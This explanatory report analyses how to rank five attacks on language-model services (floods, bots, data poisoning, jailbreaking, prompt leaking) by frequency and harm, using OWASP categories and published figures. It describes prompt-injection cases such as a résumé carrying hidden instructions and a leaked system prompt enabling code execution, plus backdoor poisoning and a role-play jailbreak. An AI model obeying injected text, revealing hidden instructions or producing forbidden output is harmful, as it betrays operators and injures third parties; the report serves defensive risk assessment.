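# Ranking attacks on large language model services by frequency and harm

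## The five attacks and what a severity ranking measures

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage, a few letters or a word at a time. Companies run these models behind chat windows, coding tools and customer-service lines. Most people use a model only as part of an LLM service, which also includes the interface, servers, data stores and tools around it. Some attacks on these services are as old as the web, such as flooding a server with traffic until it stops responding. Others are possible only because the service takes instructions in ordinary language, so anyone who can write a sentence can attempt them.

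Five kinds of attack on language model services come up repeatedly: distributed denial of service, bot attacks, data poisoning, jailbreaking and prompt leaking. A severity ranking orders attacks from worst to least severe. One widely used ranking, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, lists ten risks to applications built on language models in its latest edition (OWASP, 2026). Attacks are hard to rank because they hurt different people in different ways. A flood of traffic may lose the operator an afternoon of business. A leak of the service's hidden instructions may do no harm, or it may give a stranger the password to a database.

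### The path of a request

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chat assistant how much money she can transfer today. Her question crosses the public network to the bank's servers, where an account layer checks who she is and how many requests she has sent in the last minute. Automated programs use a similar entry point, the application programming interface (API), where a secret key replaces the login.

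Next the service combines her question with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the operator wrote and the customer does not see. The prompt may set the assistant's tone, list topics to avoid, and include facts about the business. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a banking chatbot whose system prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If the answer depends on documents that were not in the model's training data, the service looks them up and adds the relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model processes all of this as one run of text. It may call a tool, for instance to look up a balance or send an email, and then it produces the output the customer sees. Wang, Walter and colleagues (2025) describe much the same process in *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives*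 and add guardrails, which are filters that check the input and output.

Attackers can also reach the model through its training data, long before any customer uses it. Developers train the model on text from many sources and often train it further on a smaller, specialized collection. Some operators also add their users' conversations to later training.

Where an attack enters this path largely determines who can attempt it. Ordinary security, which tries to keep unauthorized people out, is still necessary. But Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* that authorized users can attack a language model too, because the attack is in the prompt. In their view, harmful prompts are so hard to tell from harmless ones that one essentially needs a second AI to judge the first one's input.

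### What each attack does

In a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic at once so that legitimate users cannot reach the service. The attack targets the network or the API layer. An attacker who only has to fill the network connection needs no account, just control of enough machines, which criminals rent out. The attacker gains only the outage, which may be used for extortion or to damage a rival. Language models make possible a variant that needs fewer requests, because each answer takes a lot of computation. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers both floods of requests and single queries that take unusually large amounts of computation, and Derner and colleagues note that a stream of such demanding prompts can work as a denial of service. This variant reaches the model itself, and the sender usually needs an account.

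A bot attack is abuse of the service by automated clients, which are programs that open accounts in bulk, scrape content or log in with stolen credentials. It enters at the account and API layer. Anyone who can write or buy a script can attempt it, although logging in with stolen credentials requires a supply of passwords or keys. A bot attack can look a lot like a flood in a traffic log, but the bot's owner, unlike someone behind a flood, needs the service to stay up. The owner gains from what the service provides, whether that is free computation billed to somebody else or enough answers to train a copy of the model. OWASP classifies this kind of copying, like floods, under unbounded consumption.

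Data poisoning alters the data that a model trains on, or the documents that a service retrieves, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, describe one form, the backdoor, in which the model works normally until its input contains a certain word or phrase that makes it give the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker needs a way to get material into the data. This may require an insider, or it may require only an account, since Derner and colleagues describe attackers who spoil a service's future training data by holding many misleading conversations with it, which is easier against a small service with little traffic. Li and Fung cite a benchmark called *BackdoorLLM*, in which attacks on open-source models worked with as few as 15 to 100 poisoned samples, but those researchers could place their samples where they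 liked, which an outsider usually cannot do with a commercial developer's data. A successful attacker can control some of the answers that other people receive, perhaps months later.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce output that its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Any user can attempt it from the prompt box, without knowing the model's architecture or having access to the machines it runs on. The attacker gains the output itself, such as a convincing phishing email or malicious code, and the person harmed by it may never have used the service.

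Prompt leaking gets a model to reveal the hidden instructions that the operator gave it. Any user can attempt this too, and the gain depends on what the operator wrote in them. Wang and colleagues observe that companies often treat their system prompts as proprietary, since a rival who has the text can reproduce the application's behavior. OWASP argues that operators should not treat the system prompt as a secret at all, and that the real danger lies in what a careless operator puts in it or relies on it to do, such as storing a password or enforcing permissions that separate software should enforce. If the bank's $5,000 limit exists only in the prompt, an attacker who reads it learns what to try to get around, but the bank could safely publish a limit that its payment system enforces. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules anyway by using the application and watching how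 it responds.

### Jailbreaking, prompt injection and prompt leaking

Prompt injection overlaps with the last two attacks. The term means input that makes a model depart from the operator's instructions. Li and Fung call it direct when the attacker types the text into the prompt, and indirect when the attacker hides it in an email, a web page or a file that the service will process later. In an indirect example from OWASP's *LLM01*, in an older edition of the list, a job applicant uploads a résumé with an injected instruction, and the employer's model recommends the applicant regardless of the résumé's actual contents. The victim is the recruiter using the model. This is not a jailbreak, because developers do not train models to refuse to recommend job applicants, and it does not leak hidden instructions.

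Sources disagree about how these terms relate. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as the form of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely, but notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. The trade publication SC Media and course notes from Loyola Marymount University follow that usage. Li and Fung say only that the two are "closely related and often overlapping". Wang and colleagues define prompt injection as a technique and a jailbreak as an attack that may use it. The classification of prompt leaking has varied even more. The older OWASP entry lists a leaked system prompt as an example of prompt injection, while the 2025 list gives such leaks their own entry. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 list renames that entry "hidden context exposure" to cover any background text an attacker can read back.

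Much of the confusion arises because prompt injection refers to a method, while jailbreaking and prompt leaking refer to results. A user who injects an instruction and gets the system prompt back has carried out both prompt injection and prompt leaking. Two security teams can therefore monitor the same service for the same month and, without either making a mistake, publish different totals for "prompt injection".

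### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists have long classified damage by which of three properties of information it affects. Derner and colleagues adapt these properties to language models. Confidentiality means only authorized people have access to the exchange with the model. Integrity means the exchange stays accurate, valid and complete. Availability means authorized users can reach the model when they need it. The five attacks affect these properties very unevenly.

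| Attack | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | No | No | Yes: users cannot reach the service |
| Bot attack | Yes, if bots enter other people's accounts or copy the model | Seldom | Sometimes, if the automated load slows the service |
| Data poisoning | Sometimes: some backdoors expose training data | Yes: wrong answers, or answers the attacker chose | Only if the model becomes too poor to use |
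| Jailbreaking | Only if the output contains private data | In a stretched sense | No |
| Prompt leaking | Yes: the hidden instructions | Indirectly, if the leak helps a later attack | No |

Jailbreaking fits poorly into the categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. When a model writes a phishing email for the person who asked for one, the service stays up and nobody reads anything they had no right to read. The model's integrity has arguably suffered, since it produced something its developer had ruled out, and Derner and colleagues reason this way. In one of their tests, they used role-playing instructions to get ChatGPT to disclose details of a prominent politician's private life, and they classified the result as damage to the model's integrity. That label is defensible, but it leaves out the politician, who was the one who stood to lose, and anyone estimating harm needs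 to know who was injured.

Others have dealt with the misfit by adding a fourth heading. Wang and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's aim into privacy breach, integrity compromise, availability disruption and misuse, and put jailbreaking under misuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) starts with availability, integrity and privacy and, according to the OECD's summary, adds "misuse violations" for generative systems. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev defines misuse as deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use.

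The three properties also miss financial harm. OWASP describes a "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the operator's pay-per-use computing bill. The service may still answer every customer promptly while the bill bankrupts the operator. These omissions affect a severity ranking because the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws, bases its measure of impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which puts jailbreaks at a disadvantage.

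### Severity and risk

Most rankings use two quantities, frequency and harm. Frequency is the number of attempts, successes or incidents per unit of time or use. An attempt is an attack that somebody tried, a success is an attack that achieved its effect, and an incident is a recorded attempt or success. A figure such as "ten thousand a month" means little unless the reader knows which of the three was counted. Harm is the loss that one successful attack causes to the operator, its users or third parties.

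Severity, in the strict sense, is harm alone: how bad is one success? Risk also takes in how likely a success is. In its simplest form,

risk = attempts per month × share of attempts that succeed × harm per success.

A hypothetical example shows how much severity and risk can differ. An operator sees 10,000 jailbreak attempts a month, of which 1% succeed, and each success costs $50 to clean up, for a total of $5,000 a month. The same operator expects one successful poisoning of its data every ten years, at a cost of $600,000, which also averages $5,000 a month. The two attacks carry equal risk, even though one successful poisoning is 12,000 times as severe as one successful jailbreak.

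It is often unclear whether published rankings order attacks by frequency or by harm. OWASP presents its 2026 list as a guide to the "most critical security risks", and "critical" could mean either. Prompt injection ranks first on that list, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the number of recorded incidents is relatively low. The top ranking is consistent with that low number if the experts were judging how much harm a successful attack would do, or if they suspected that most successful attacks go unrecorded.

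Many rankings combine frequency and harm in a single score. A weight is the share of the final score that goes to one criterion or one source of evidence, and weighted severity is a score that combines frequency, harm and any other criteria using stated weights. If frequency and harm each run from 0 to 10, and the weights are 0.7 for harm and 0.3 for frequency, an attack with harm 8 and frequency 2 scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. The term "weighted severity" is slightly misleading, because a score that includes frequency is closer to risk than to severity in the strict sense, so the 6.2 does not measure how much harm one such attack would do.

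### What a ranking is for

These numbers suit different decisions, so an operator who uses one ranking for all of them will get some wrong. A defense budget should follow risk, because the money should go where it prevents the most loss over the year, whether from a rare disaster or a daily nuisance. The order of repair should also follow risk, but the risk that each flaw poses to the particular service. A bank whose system prompt contains no secrets can put prompt leaking near the bottom, whatever a general list recommends. A company that runs a bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report, often before anyone has exploited it, so the payment has to depend on how much harm a successful attack would do. Incident reporting concerns a single past event, and the harm it actually did determines whether the operator must tell a regulator or its customers.

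Whoever makes a ranking must first define the categories, because nobody can count jailbreaks before deciding whether a leaked system prompt is one. The next step is to estimate how often each attack occurs, stating the unit, and how much harm one success does. Harm is measured in dollars, hours of outage and injuries to people, so it must then be converted to scores on a common scale. The weights come after that, since a weight of 0.7 on harm means nothing until the scale for harm exists. The last step is to compare the finished ranking with evidence such as recorded incidents. This tests the ranking only if those incidents were not used to set the scores; otherwise the ranking will agree with the record because it was partly based on it.

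## Drawing up categories that can be compared

The names of the five attacks describe different aspects of an attack. A bot is a means that attackers can use for almost anything, while denial of service is an effect. Jailbreaking breaks a rule that a developer gave the model, prompt leaking is a disclosure, and data poisoning is named after the attacker's point of entry. One attack can therefore fit several categories, as when an attacker uses bots to cause a denial of service, so a count of each category would not show which kind of attack was most common.

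Suppose a criminal uses a botnet of a few thousand hijacked computers to send long questions to a company's chat assistant until the model has no capacity left for customers. The company's fraud team records a bot attack because the clients are automated, while the network team records a DDoS attack because customers cannot get an answer. The company's annual report then counts the same attack twice.

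### Rules for a usable list

A list meant for comparison should divide attacks on a single basis, such as their effect or the route by which they enter. Otherwise the same event can fit several categories. *How Bots Attack Large Language Models* (Downey, 2025) goes through all ten categories of OWASP's 2025 list and finds a use for bots in each, from breaking into accounts that hold training data to sending prompt after prompt in the hope that one answer contains a secret. Downey writes for F5, which sells protection against bots, so he has a commercial reason to find them in every category. Still, his main point, that attackers automate to work at scale, is hard to dispute. If he is right, a separate "bot attack" category would include many incidents that also belong in the others, and it could rank first just because automation is common. That ranking would encourage an operator to buy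 bot protection without showing what the bots had been doing. It is safer to record the means, route and effect of each event in separate fields, and to rank on one field at a time.

Some events will fit two categories because attacks have stages. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker extracts a system prompt that forbids the model to execute code, uses prompt injection to get around that instruction, and then runs code on a remote machine. Suppose this happens 30 times in a year and costs the operator $1,000 each time, for a total of $30,000. If a table enters every event under both prompt leaking and prompt injection, the rows will add up to $60,000. Double counting also moves both categories up the ranking relative to any category whose events are counted only once.

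The list needs a rule for events that fit two categories, and the right rule depends on what the ranking will be used to decide. Filing each event under its first step suits someone choosing where to block attacks, while filing it under the step that caused the loss suits a ranking by harm. Giving half an event to each category keeps the total correct but counts 30 such leaks as 15. A team can also keep both labels, as long as nobody adds the rows together.

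Classifying events in a fixed order keeps the five attack categories from overlapping. Anything that takes the service down counts as denial of service, whatever sent the traffic. Of the remaining events, those that came through altered data count as poisoning, even if the result was forbidden output. Among the rest, disclosure of the hidden instructions counts as prompt leaking, and other forbidden output obtained through a prompt counts as jailbreaking. "Bot attack" covers the remaining automated abuse, such as using stolen accounts to run up a bill. The scheme is untidy because it still mixes effects with routes, but it puts every event in exactly one category.

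Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing for AI agents, describes a few such boundaries in OWASP's 2026 edition. Unsafe use of a model's output belongs to improper output handling, incorrect output belongs to misinformation, and checking the model's input belongs to prompt injection. Other categories in OWASP's lists overlap. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* acknowledges that the entry on poisoning discusses some of the same risks, and a tampered model that a company downloads from a public site could go under either. This overlap is harmless in a guide for developers, but it matters to anyone who uses the categories for counting.

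### How splitting a category changes the order

Categories should also be of similar breadth. Suppose an operator's log for one year holds 60 jailbreaks and 40 denials of service, so jailbreaking ranks first. If the jailbreaks are then divided by what the model produced, into 20 malicious programs, 20 fraudulent emails and 20 disclosures of private information, denial of service ranks first, even though the log has not changed.

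| Category | Incidents, jailbreaking whole | Incidents, jailbreaking split |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaking | 60 | – |
| Denial of service | 40 | 40 |
| Jailbreaking: malicious programs | – | 20 |
| Jailbreaking: fraudulent emails | – | 20 |
| Jailbreaking: private information | – | 20 |

Denial of service now ranks first and the jailbreak subtypes tie for second, although the attacks and the records have not changed. If someone then splits denial of service into 25 traffic floods and 15 attacks with resource-intensive queries, floods rank first and resource-intensive queries rank last. Whoever draws up the categories can unintentionally determine which attack ranks first.

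Splitting a category can lower its rank even when frequency is multiplied by harm. If each jailbreak costs $100 and each denial of service costs $120, jailbreaks rank first as a single category, with a total cost of $6,000 against $4,800. If jailbreaks are split into three equal subtypes, each subtype costs only $2,000 in total and ranks below denial of service.

Splitting a category is still right when its subtypes differ a lot in harm. Suppose the 20 malicious programs cost $250 each and the other 40 jailbreaks cost $25 each. The total is still $6,000, but the malicious programs account for $5,000 of it, more than all the denials of service together. The operator can then see which jailbreaks to spend money on preventing, which an average of $100 per jailbreak would hide.

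A practical test of a category's breadth is whether one defense, run by one team, would deal with most of the attacks in it, though breadth has no exact measure. Whoever makes the ranking should choose the level of detail before looking at the counts and, where the choice is doubtful, rank the attacks at both levels. If the same attack comes first both times, its position is much more reliable.

OWASP faced the same choice in 2026. According to Respan, it put instructions hidden in images and audio under prompt injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling, because narrow new categories would have fragmented the list without benefit. It had earlier merged "model theft", a separate category in 2023, into unbounded consumption. These decisions are sensible for a list limited to ten entries. But each merger broadens a category, so it includes more incidents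 even if attackers do nothing new.

### Finding the five attacks in OWASP's lists

Published evidence often uses OWASP's categories, so anyone ranking the five attacks has to match those categories to the attacks. The number in each label below is the category's place in that year's list, so a label is ambiguous without its year. LLM06, for example, was excessive agency (a model with more power to act than its job requires) in 2025 and is unbounded consumption in 2026.

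| Attack | 2025 category | 2026 category | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Partial: the category also covers inflated bills and model copying, and may miss pure network floods |
| Bot attack | None | None | Incidents scatter according to what the bots do |
| Data poisoning | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Close, with overlaps at the edges |
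| Jailbreaking | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | One part of a broader category |
| Prompt leaking | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Close in 2025; one part of a broader category in 2026 |

OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* disagrees, calling them "ultimately two distinct techniques", though each can aid the other. A team that follows IBM has no obvious OWASP category for a jailbreak that involves no injection. OWASP's 2026 definition of prompt injection, as Infosecurity Magazine gives it, is broad enough to include jailbreaks because it covers any input that alters the model's behavior in ways the application's developer did not intend. Under that definition, the number of prompt injections is an upper limit on the number of jailbreaks carried out through prompts, but a poor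 estimate of it. Retraining a model to remove its safety behavior can also stop it from refusing requests. Respan reports that the 2026 edition classifies this as data and model poisoning, although the forbidden output may be identical to what a jailbreak produces.

Unbounded consumption is an imperfect match for denial of service. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a failure to limit inferences, the computations that produce a model's answers. A flood that fills the network connection before any request reaches the model causes no inference, so on a strict reading the most traditional kind of DDoS falls outside the category. Operators would have to look for such floods in ordinary network statistics. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that the new edition has moved the emphasis from denial of service to "cost asymmetry", where the attacker spends almost nothing to make the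 operator spend a great deal. A rise in this category's ranking may therefore have little to do with DDoS.

The lists use the same name for poisoning, but the category overlaps with others. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampering with the data used for pre-training (general learning), fine-tuning (specialized training) and embedding, which turns text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. The 2026 edition extends this to data that a service retrieves or reuses. But SC Media lists poisoned retrieval results under vector and embedding weaknesses, and a planted document that contains instructions for the model is also an indirect prompt injection. The same document could therefore fit three categories. Respan's account of the 2026 entries suggests a way to choose between them. In that account, embedding weaknesses exploit the mechanics of the search and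 can work on text that contains no instructions. On that basis, planted instructions count as injection, manipulation of the search as an embedding weakness, and false content as poisoning.

Prompt leaking changed most between the editions. "Hidden context" means everything the application gives the model that the user is not supposed to see. SecureFlag lists the system prompt, developer instructions, policy text retrieved from a knowledge base, and descriptions of the tools the model can call. Exposure includes inferring or reconstructing this material, as well as getting the model to repeat it. It becomes a security matter when the material contains or reveals something that significantly increases what an attacker can do, such as a password or the logic of a permission check.

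The new scope makes counts from the two editions hard to compare, because the figure can rise or fall with no change in the attacks. Suppose a service leaks its system prompt 10 times and its tool descriptions 15 times. An analyst would probably count 10 incidents under the 2025 name and 25 under the 2026 name. If only 6 of the 25 gave an attacker anything useful, a strict analyst would count 6. Double counting is also likely, because the 2026 document, as Invicti reports, treats exposure mainly as an amplifier of other risks. A leaked tool description helps an attacker misuse the tool, and a leaked password already falls under a separate category, sensitive information disclosure.

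Bots have no entry in either edition. Bots that use stolen credentials to get free computation or that copy the model fall under unbounded consumption, and those that extract personal data fall under sensitive information disclosure. A program that opens ten thousand accounts and leaves them idle fits none of the entries, although the operator still has to clean up. Downey mentions that OWASP also has a set of "automated threats", which includes denial of service, so bots and floods overlap there too. Anyone who wants a figure for bot attacks has to build it from the individual records, which is possible only if they show whether the client was automated.

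### Taxonomies built on another basis

Some academic surveys divide attacks by the stage of a model's life. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 vulnerabilities into training, inference and deployment (the model's connection to interfaces, plug-ins and other software). Sorting by stage helps a company decide when to spend money on security. Flaws from training are hard to find afterwards because they sit in the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Flaws at inference are easier to see, but attackers can keep adjusting their prompts in response to what the model does. Deployment flaws often come from the design of the whole system, so changing the model alone seldom fixes them.

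The same division does little to help compare jailbreaking with prompt leaking, since both happen while the model is answering. It also splits data poisoning in two, because a poisoned training file belongs to training and a poisoned document in a live retrieval store does not. Of the papers that De Maio and colleagues reviewed, 39 concern inference, 18 training and 10 deployment. These counts cannot show how often attackers strike at each stage, because they measure researchers' attention and because the survey deliberately focused on vulnerabilities that earlier surveys had neglected.

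Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *LLM Security*, classify attacks on a related basis, the attacker's influence. "Causative" attacks alter the data that the model learns from, and "exploratory" attacks only send input to a finished model. Attacks can then be compared by the access they require, which affects frequency because far more people can type a prompt than can alter a training set. The finer categories are less consistent. The survey lists backdoors and data poisoning separately, although it describes backdoor attackers as poisoning the training data, so someone who took counts from these categories could count the same attack twice. It also places among the training attacks one that changes only the worked examples in a prompt, which happens after training.

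Attacks can also be grouped by target. De Maio and colleagues summarize a survey by Yao and colleagues that separates threats inherent to AI, such as data poisoning and the extraction of training data, from threats that any software faces, such as remote code execution. An operator could use this division to split a budget between the people who maintain the model and the people who maintain the servers. Of the five attacks, jailbreaking clearly targets the model, and a plain network flood clearly targets the infrastructure. The botnet that sends long questions is harder to classify because it uses an old method to exhaust the model itself, so both teams could reasonably claim the budget for defending against it.

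## Estimating how often each attack happens

Published counts of the five attacks cannot be compared directly because they use different units. The units differ because each publisher can observe only part of what happens. A network company can measure a flood but usually cannot tell whether a chat answer broke a rule, so it reports a number of attacks or a volume of traffic. Sellers of bot protection report the share of web requests that come from bots, or the number of accounts that bots broke into. Jailbreak researchers report attempts and the percentage that worked. Prompt leaks become known when somebody posts a system prompt online, and poisoning becomes known when somebody finds a dataset or model that an attacker has altered.

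The most useful common unit is successful attacks per service per year. Most budgets run for a year, and an analyst can multiply a frequency in this unit by the harm per success.

### Converting the counts to one unit

The conversion needs three numbers:

successes per service per year = (attempts per year ÷ number of services) × share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose 200 chat services together log 6,000 floods in a quarter, and one flood in 400 takes a service offline. At that rate, the services receive 24,000 floods a year, an average of 120 floods and 0.3 outages per service. Published figures nearly always omit the number of services, the number of floods, or the share of floods that cause an outage.

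Even estimating a yearly total from one quarter's count can produce a large error. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for a large part of the web and sells protection against floods, counted 935 attacks above one terabit per second in the first half of 2026, 805 of them in the second quarter, and 251 in the third quarter. Multiplying the second-quarter count by four gives 3,220 attacks a year, while using the third-quarter count gives 1,004. Cloudflare's total for the first nine months was 1,186.

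Dividing by the number of services matters because attacks increase when there are more services to attack. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. They recommend fixing the question in advance in the form "Among [subjects] that [are exposed], how many [events] per [period]?" For prompt leaking, the question might be "Among public customer-service assistants that have a system prompt, how many disclosures of it per calendar year?" Writing the question down forces the analyst to decide whether ten users extracting the same prompt count as one disclosure or ten, a decision that is easy to overlook.

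### What each kind of source records

Vulnerability databases list flaws in software, so they do not measure how often attacks happen. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, that left about 300,000 servers on the public internet leaking prompts and keys. The flaw is one entry no matter how many of those servers attackers exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a narrower catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but its entries do not give the number of victims either. Jailbreaks seldom fit these databases because a persuasive prompt is not a defect in a particular version of a program.

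Harm databases record events, mostly from the news. Contributors submit media reports to the AI Incident Database, a public collection. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach it, almost all from reports in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases over-represent large English-speaking companies. The databases are therefore a poor guide to attacks on a small operator, because newspapers would not cover its leaked system prompt.

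Entries in a harm database also represent widely different numbers of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few entries summarized statements about large numbers of users. Similarly, one entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Driven Bot Attacks Surge 12.5x, Dominate Internet Traffic in 2025* (2026), covers a year of attacks around the world because it is about a company's annual report on bots. Combining databases can also lead to overcounting. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws on three incident collections, cautions that different collections may record related events separately. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, OWASP's 6,639 incidents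 come from vulnerability databases and a harm database, so they mix flaws with events.

Network telemetry is a company's record of traffic on its own network. It is the best record of attempted floods, including those the target never noticed, but it covers only that company's customers. It also overrepresents failed attacks, because protection companies report the attacks they block.

Honeypots are decoy servers with no real users, so nearly every visit is suspicious. GreyNoise, a company that runs them, recorded about 91,000 attack sessions probing LLM deployments in a single quarter, according to Check Point Research. This shows that attackers look for exposed model servers, but it does not give an attack rate for any real service. The total depends on how many decoys GreyNoise runs, and it leaves out attackers who go directly to a chosen target, such as a particular bank.

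The logs of LLM applications record both the prompt and the answer, so only they can show both that someone attempted a jailbreak and that it worked, but operators rarely publish them. Most public figures come from security companies that monitor their customers' applications, and operators who pay for monitoring may not be typical. Model providers also publish accounts of misuse, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the totals in OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures are biased because they depend on how much each company invests in detection.

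Bug bounty figures are counts of reports from people who hope to be paid. Singh (2026) says in *The 2026 LLM Jailbreak Landscape* that reports of prompt injection grew by 540% in 2025 on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for other companies. The figure is second-hand and has no starting number, so it could mean a rise from 10 reports to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400. Reports would also increase if more companies began paying for them, even if criminals did not change their behavior.

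### The most recent figures

Nearly all the figures below come from companies that sell the corresponding defense. Thales, for instance, publishes an annual report on bots (Thales, 2026) and sells a product that blocks them. This commercial interest affects which counts the companies publish and how they define an attack, though it does not make the counts false.

| Attack | Figure | Period and sample | Publisher |
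|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS, all targets | 18.2 million network-layer attacks; 14.4 trillion HTTP requests | July–September 2026; Cloudflare's network | Cloudflare; sells DDoS protection |
| Bot attack | 40% of web traffic from malicious bots | 2025; traffic that Thales observed, all industries | Thales; sells bot protection |
| Jailbreaking and prompt injection | Long malicious prompts approaching 1% of everything observed | May 2026; Check Point's own monitoring | Check Point Research; sells AI security |
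| Prompt leaking | The most common goal among the attacks reviewed | Late 2025; attacks that Check Point reviewed | Check Point Research; sells AI security |
| Data poisoning | 50 cases, from 31 companies | Published February 2026; links that alter an assistant's memory | Microsoft, cited by Check Point Research; both sell security products |

#### Floods

Network-layer attacks try to fill the connection or exhaust network equipment, while HTTP attacks send requests like those a web browser sends. Cloudflare's 18.2 million network-layer attacks are about three times the 5.9 million it counted in the same quarter of 2025. The 2025 report's headline total of 8.3 million is not comparable with the 18.2 million because it also includes 2.4 million HTTP attacks. For HTTP floods, the 2026 report gives the number of requests instead of the number of attacks, and a single attack can consist of millions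 of requests.

Cloudflare's *DDoS threat report for 2025 Q3* (2025) found that HTTP attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% in September 2025, to about four and a half times the previous month's level. This figure is the largest jump, not the average, and the report gives no starting level. One very large flood could account for the rise without any increase in the number of attacks. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* says that the largest floods of that quarter "heavily targeted" customers offering generative AI.

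Cloudflare's count is decent evidence that attackers target AI services, but it gives no outage rate. Cloudflare blocked every attack it counted, so the attackers' success rate was zero, and that figure doesn't apply to a service without such protection. An operator would do better to count its own outages and identify which ones were caused by a flood of traffic. Floods of questions that take a lot of computation need a separate count, since network equipment may classify a modest number of well-formed questions as ordinary use.

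#### Bots

Malicious bots' share of traffic can change even when the bots do nothing new. If a site gets 60 requests from people and 40 from malicious bots, the bots' share is 40%. If people send only 40 requests the next day and the bots still send 40, the bots' share rises to 50%. It is also uncertain which bots are malicious. As Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* notes, legitimate and malicious automation use similar channels and infrastructure, so an AI agent comparing prices for a customer can look much like a scraper.

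Converting requests to successes is even harder. Suppose a service receives 500 million requests a year and 40% of them, or 200 million, are malicious. The 40% is already a guess for this service, because Thales measured web traffic in general. Those malicious requests might belong to 50 campaigns, 5 of which break into a total of 3,000 accounts. The yearly number of successes is then 5 if we count campaigns or 3,000 if we count accounts. Either count works if the estimate of harm uses the same unit, since the loss from a campaign is far larger than the loss from one account.

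#### Jailbreaks

The most quoted success rate comes from Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI applications and in 2024 examined telemetry from more than 2,000 of them. SC Media reported that one in five jailbreak attempts succeeded and that the average attack took 42 seconds. Models and defenses have both changed since then, so the rate is out of date.

In newer data on attempted attacks, Check Point Research's detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. The company links long prompts to instructions hidden in web pages and documents, so the rise is better evidence of indirect prompt injection than of users typing jailbreaks. Bitsight, another security company, tracked jailbreak activity on forums, code repositories and messaging channels from July 2025 to July 2026. It describes the early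 material as unverified and often ineffective, so counting posts would measure interest in jailbreaks rather than attacks.

The missing number is the success rate, which usually can't be taken from a laboratory test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why. An "attack success rate" is the share of goals that the attacker met, but a researcher may allow one try per goal or hundreds. In a published comparison that the paper discusses, one method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 answers to choose from for each harmful request and the second had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

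A success rate and the number of attempts it is multiplied by must use the same unit, whether that is a prompt, a conversation or a person. Suppose 100 people each try 392 times to get a forbidden answer, with a 1% chance each time. The service receives 39,200 prompts and gives about 392 forbidden answers, and about 98 of the 100 people get at least one. An analyst who multiplies the number of prompts by the 98% per-person rate will report more than 38,000 successes.

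Mistakes in judging the answers distort the count as well. Most studies use a program to decide whether an answer broke the rules. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

Most attempts in real logs fail, so false alarms outnumber the real successes that a judge flags. If 1% of 10,000 attempts succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will flag 90 real jailbreaks and 495 harmless answers. That is 585 flagged answers, when only 100 attempts succeeded. An operator can estimate both error rates by having people check a sample of flagged and unflagged answers, then use those rates to calculate the true success rate from the number flagged.

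#### Leaked prompts and poisoned data

Check Point Research only ranks prompt leaking among attackers' goals, and a rank cannot be converted to a rate. Counting the system prompts posted online would not give a rate either, because many users may extract the same prompt before one of them publishes it, and the model may have made up some of the published prompts. An operator can search its service's outputs for passages of the system prompt, which catches word-for-word leaks but misses paraphrases and translations.

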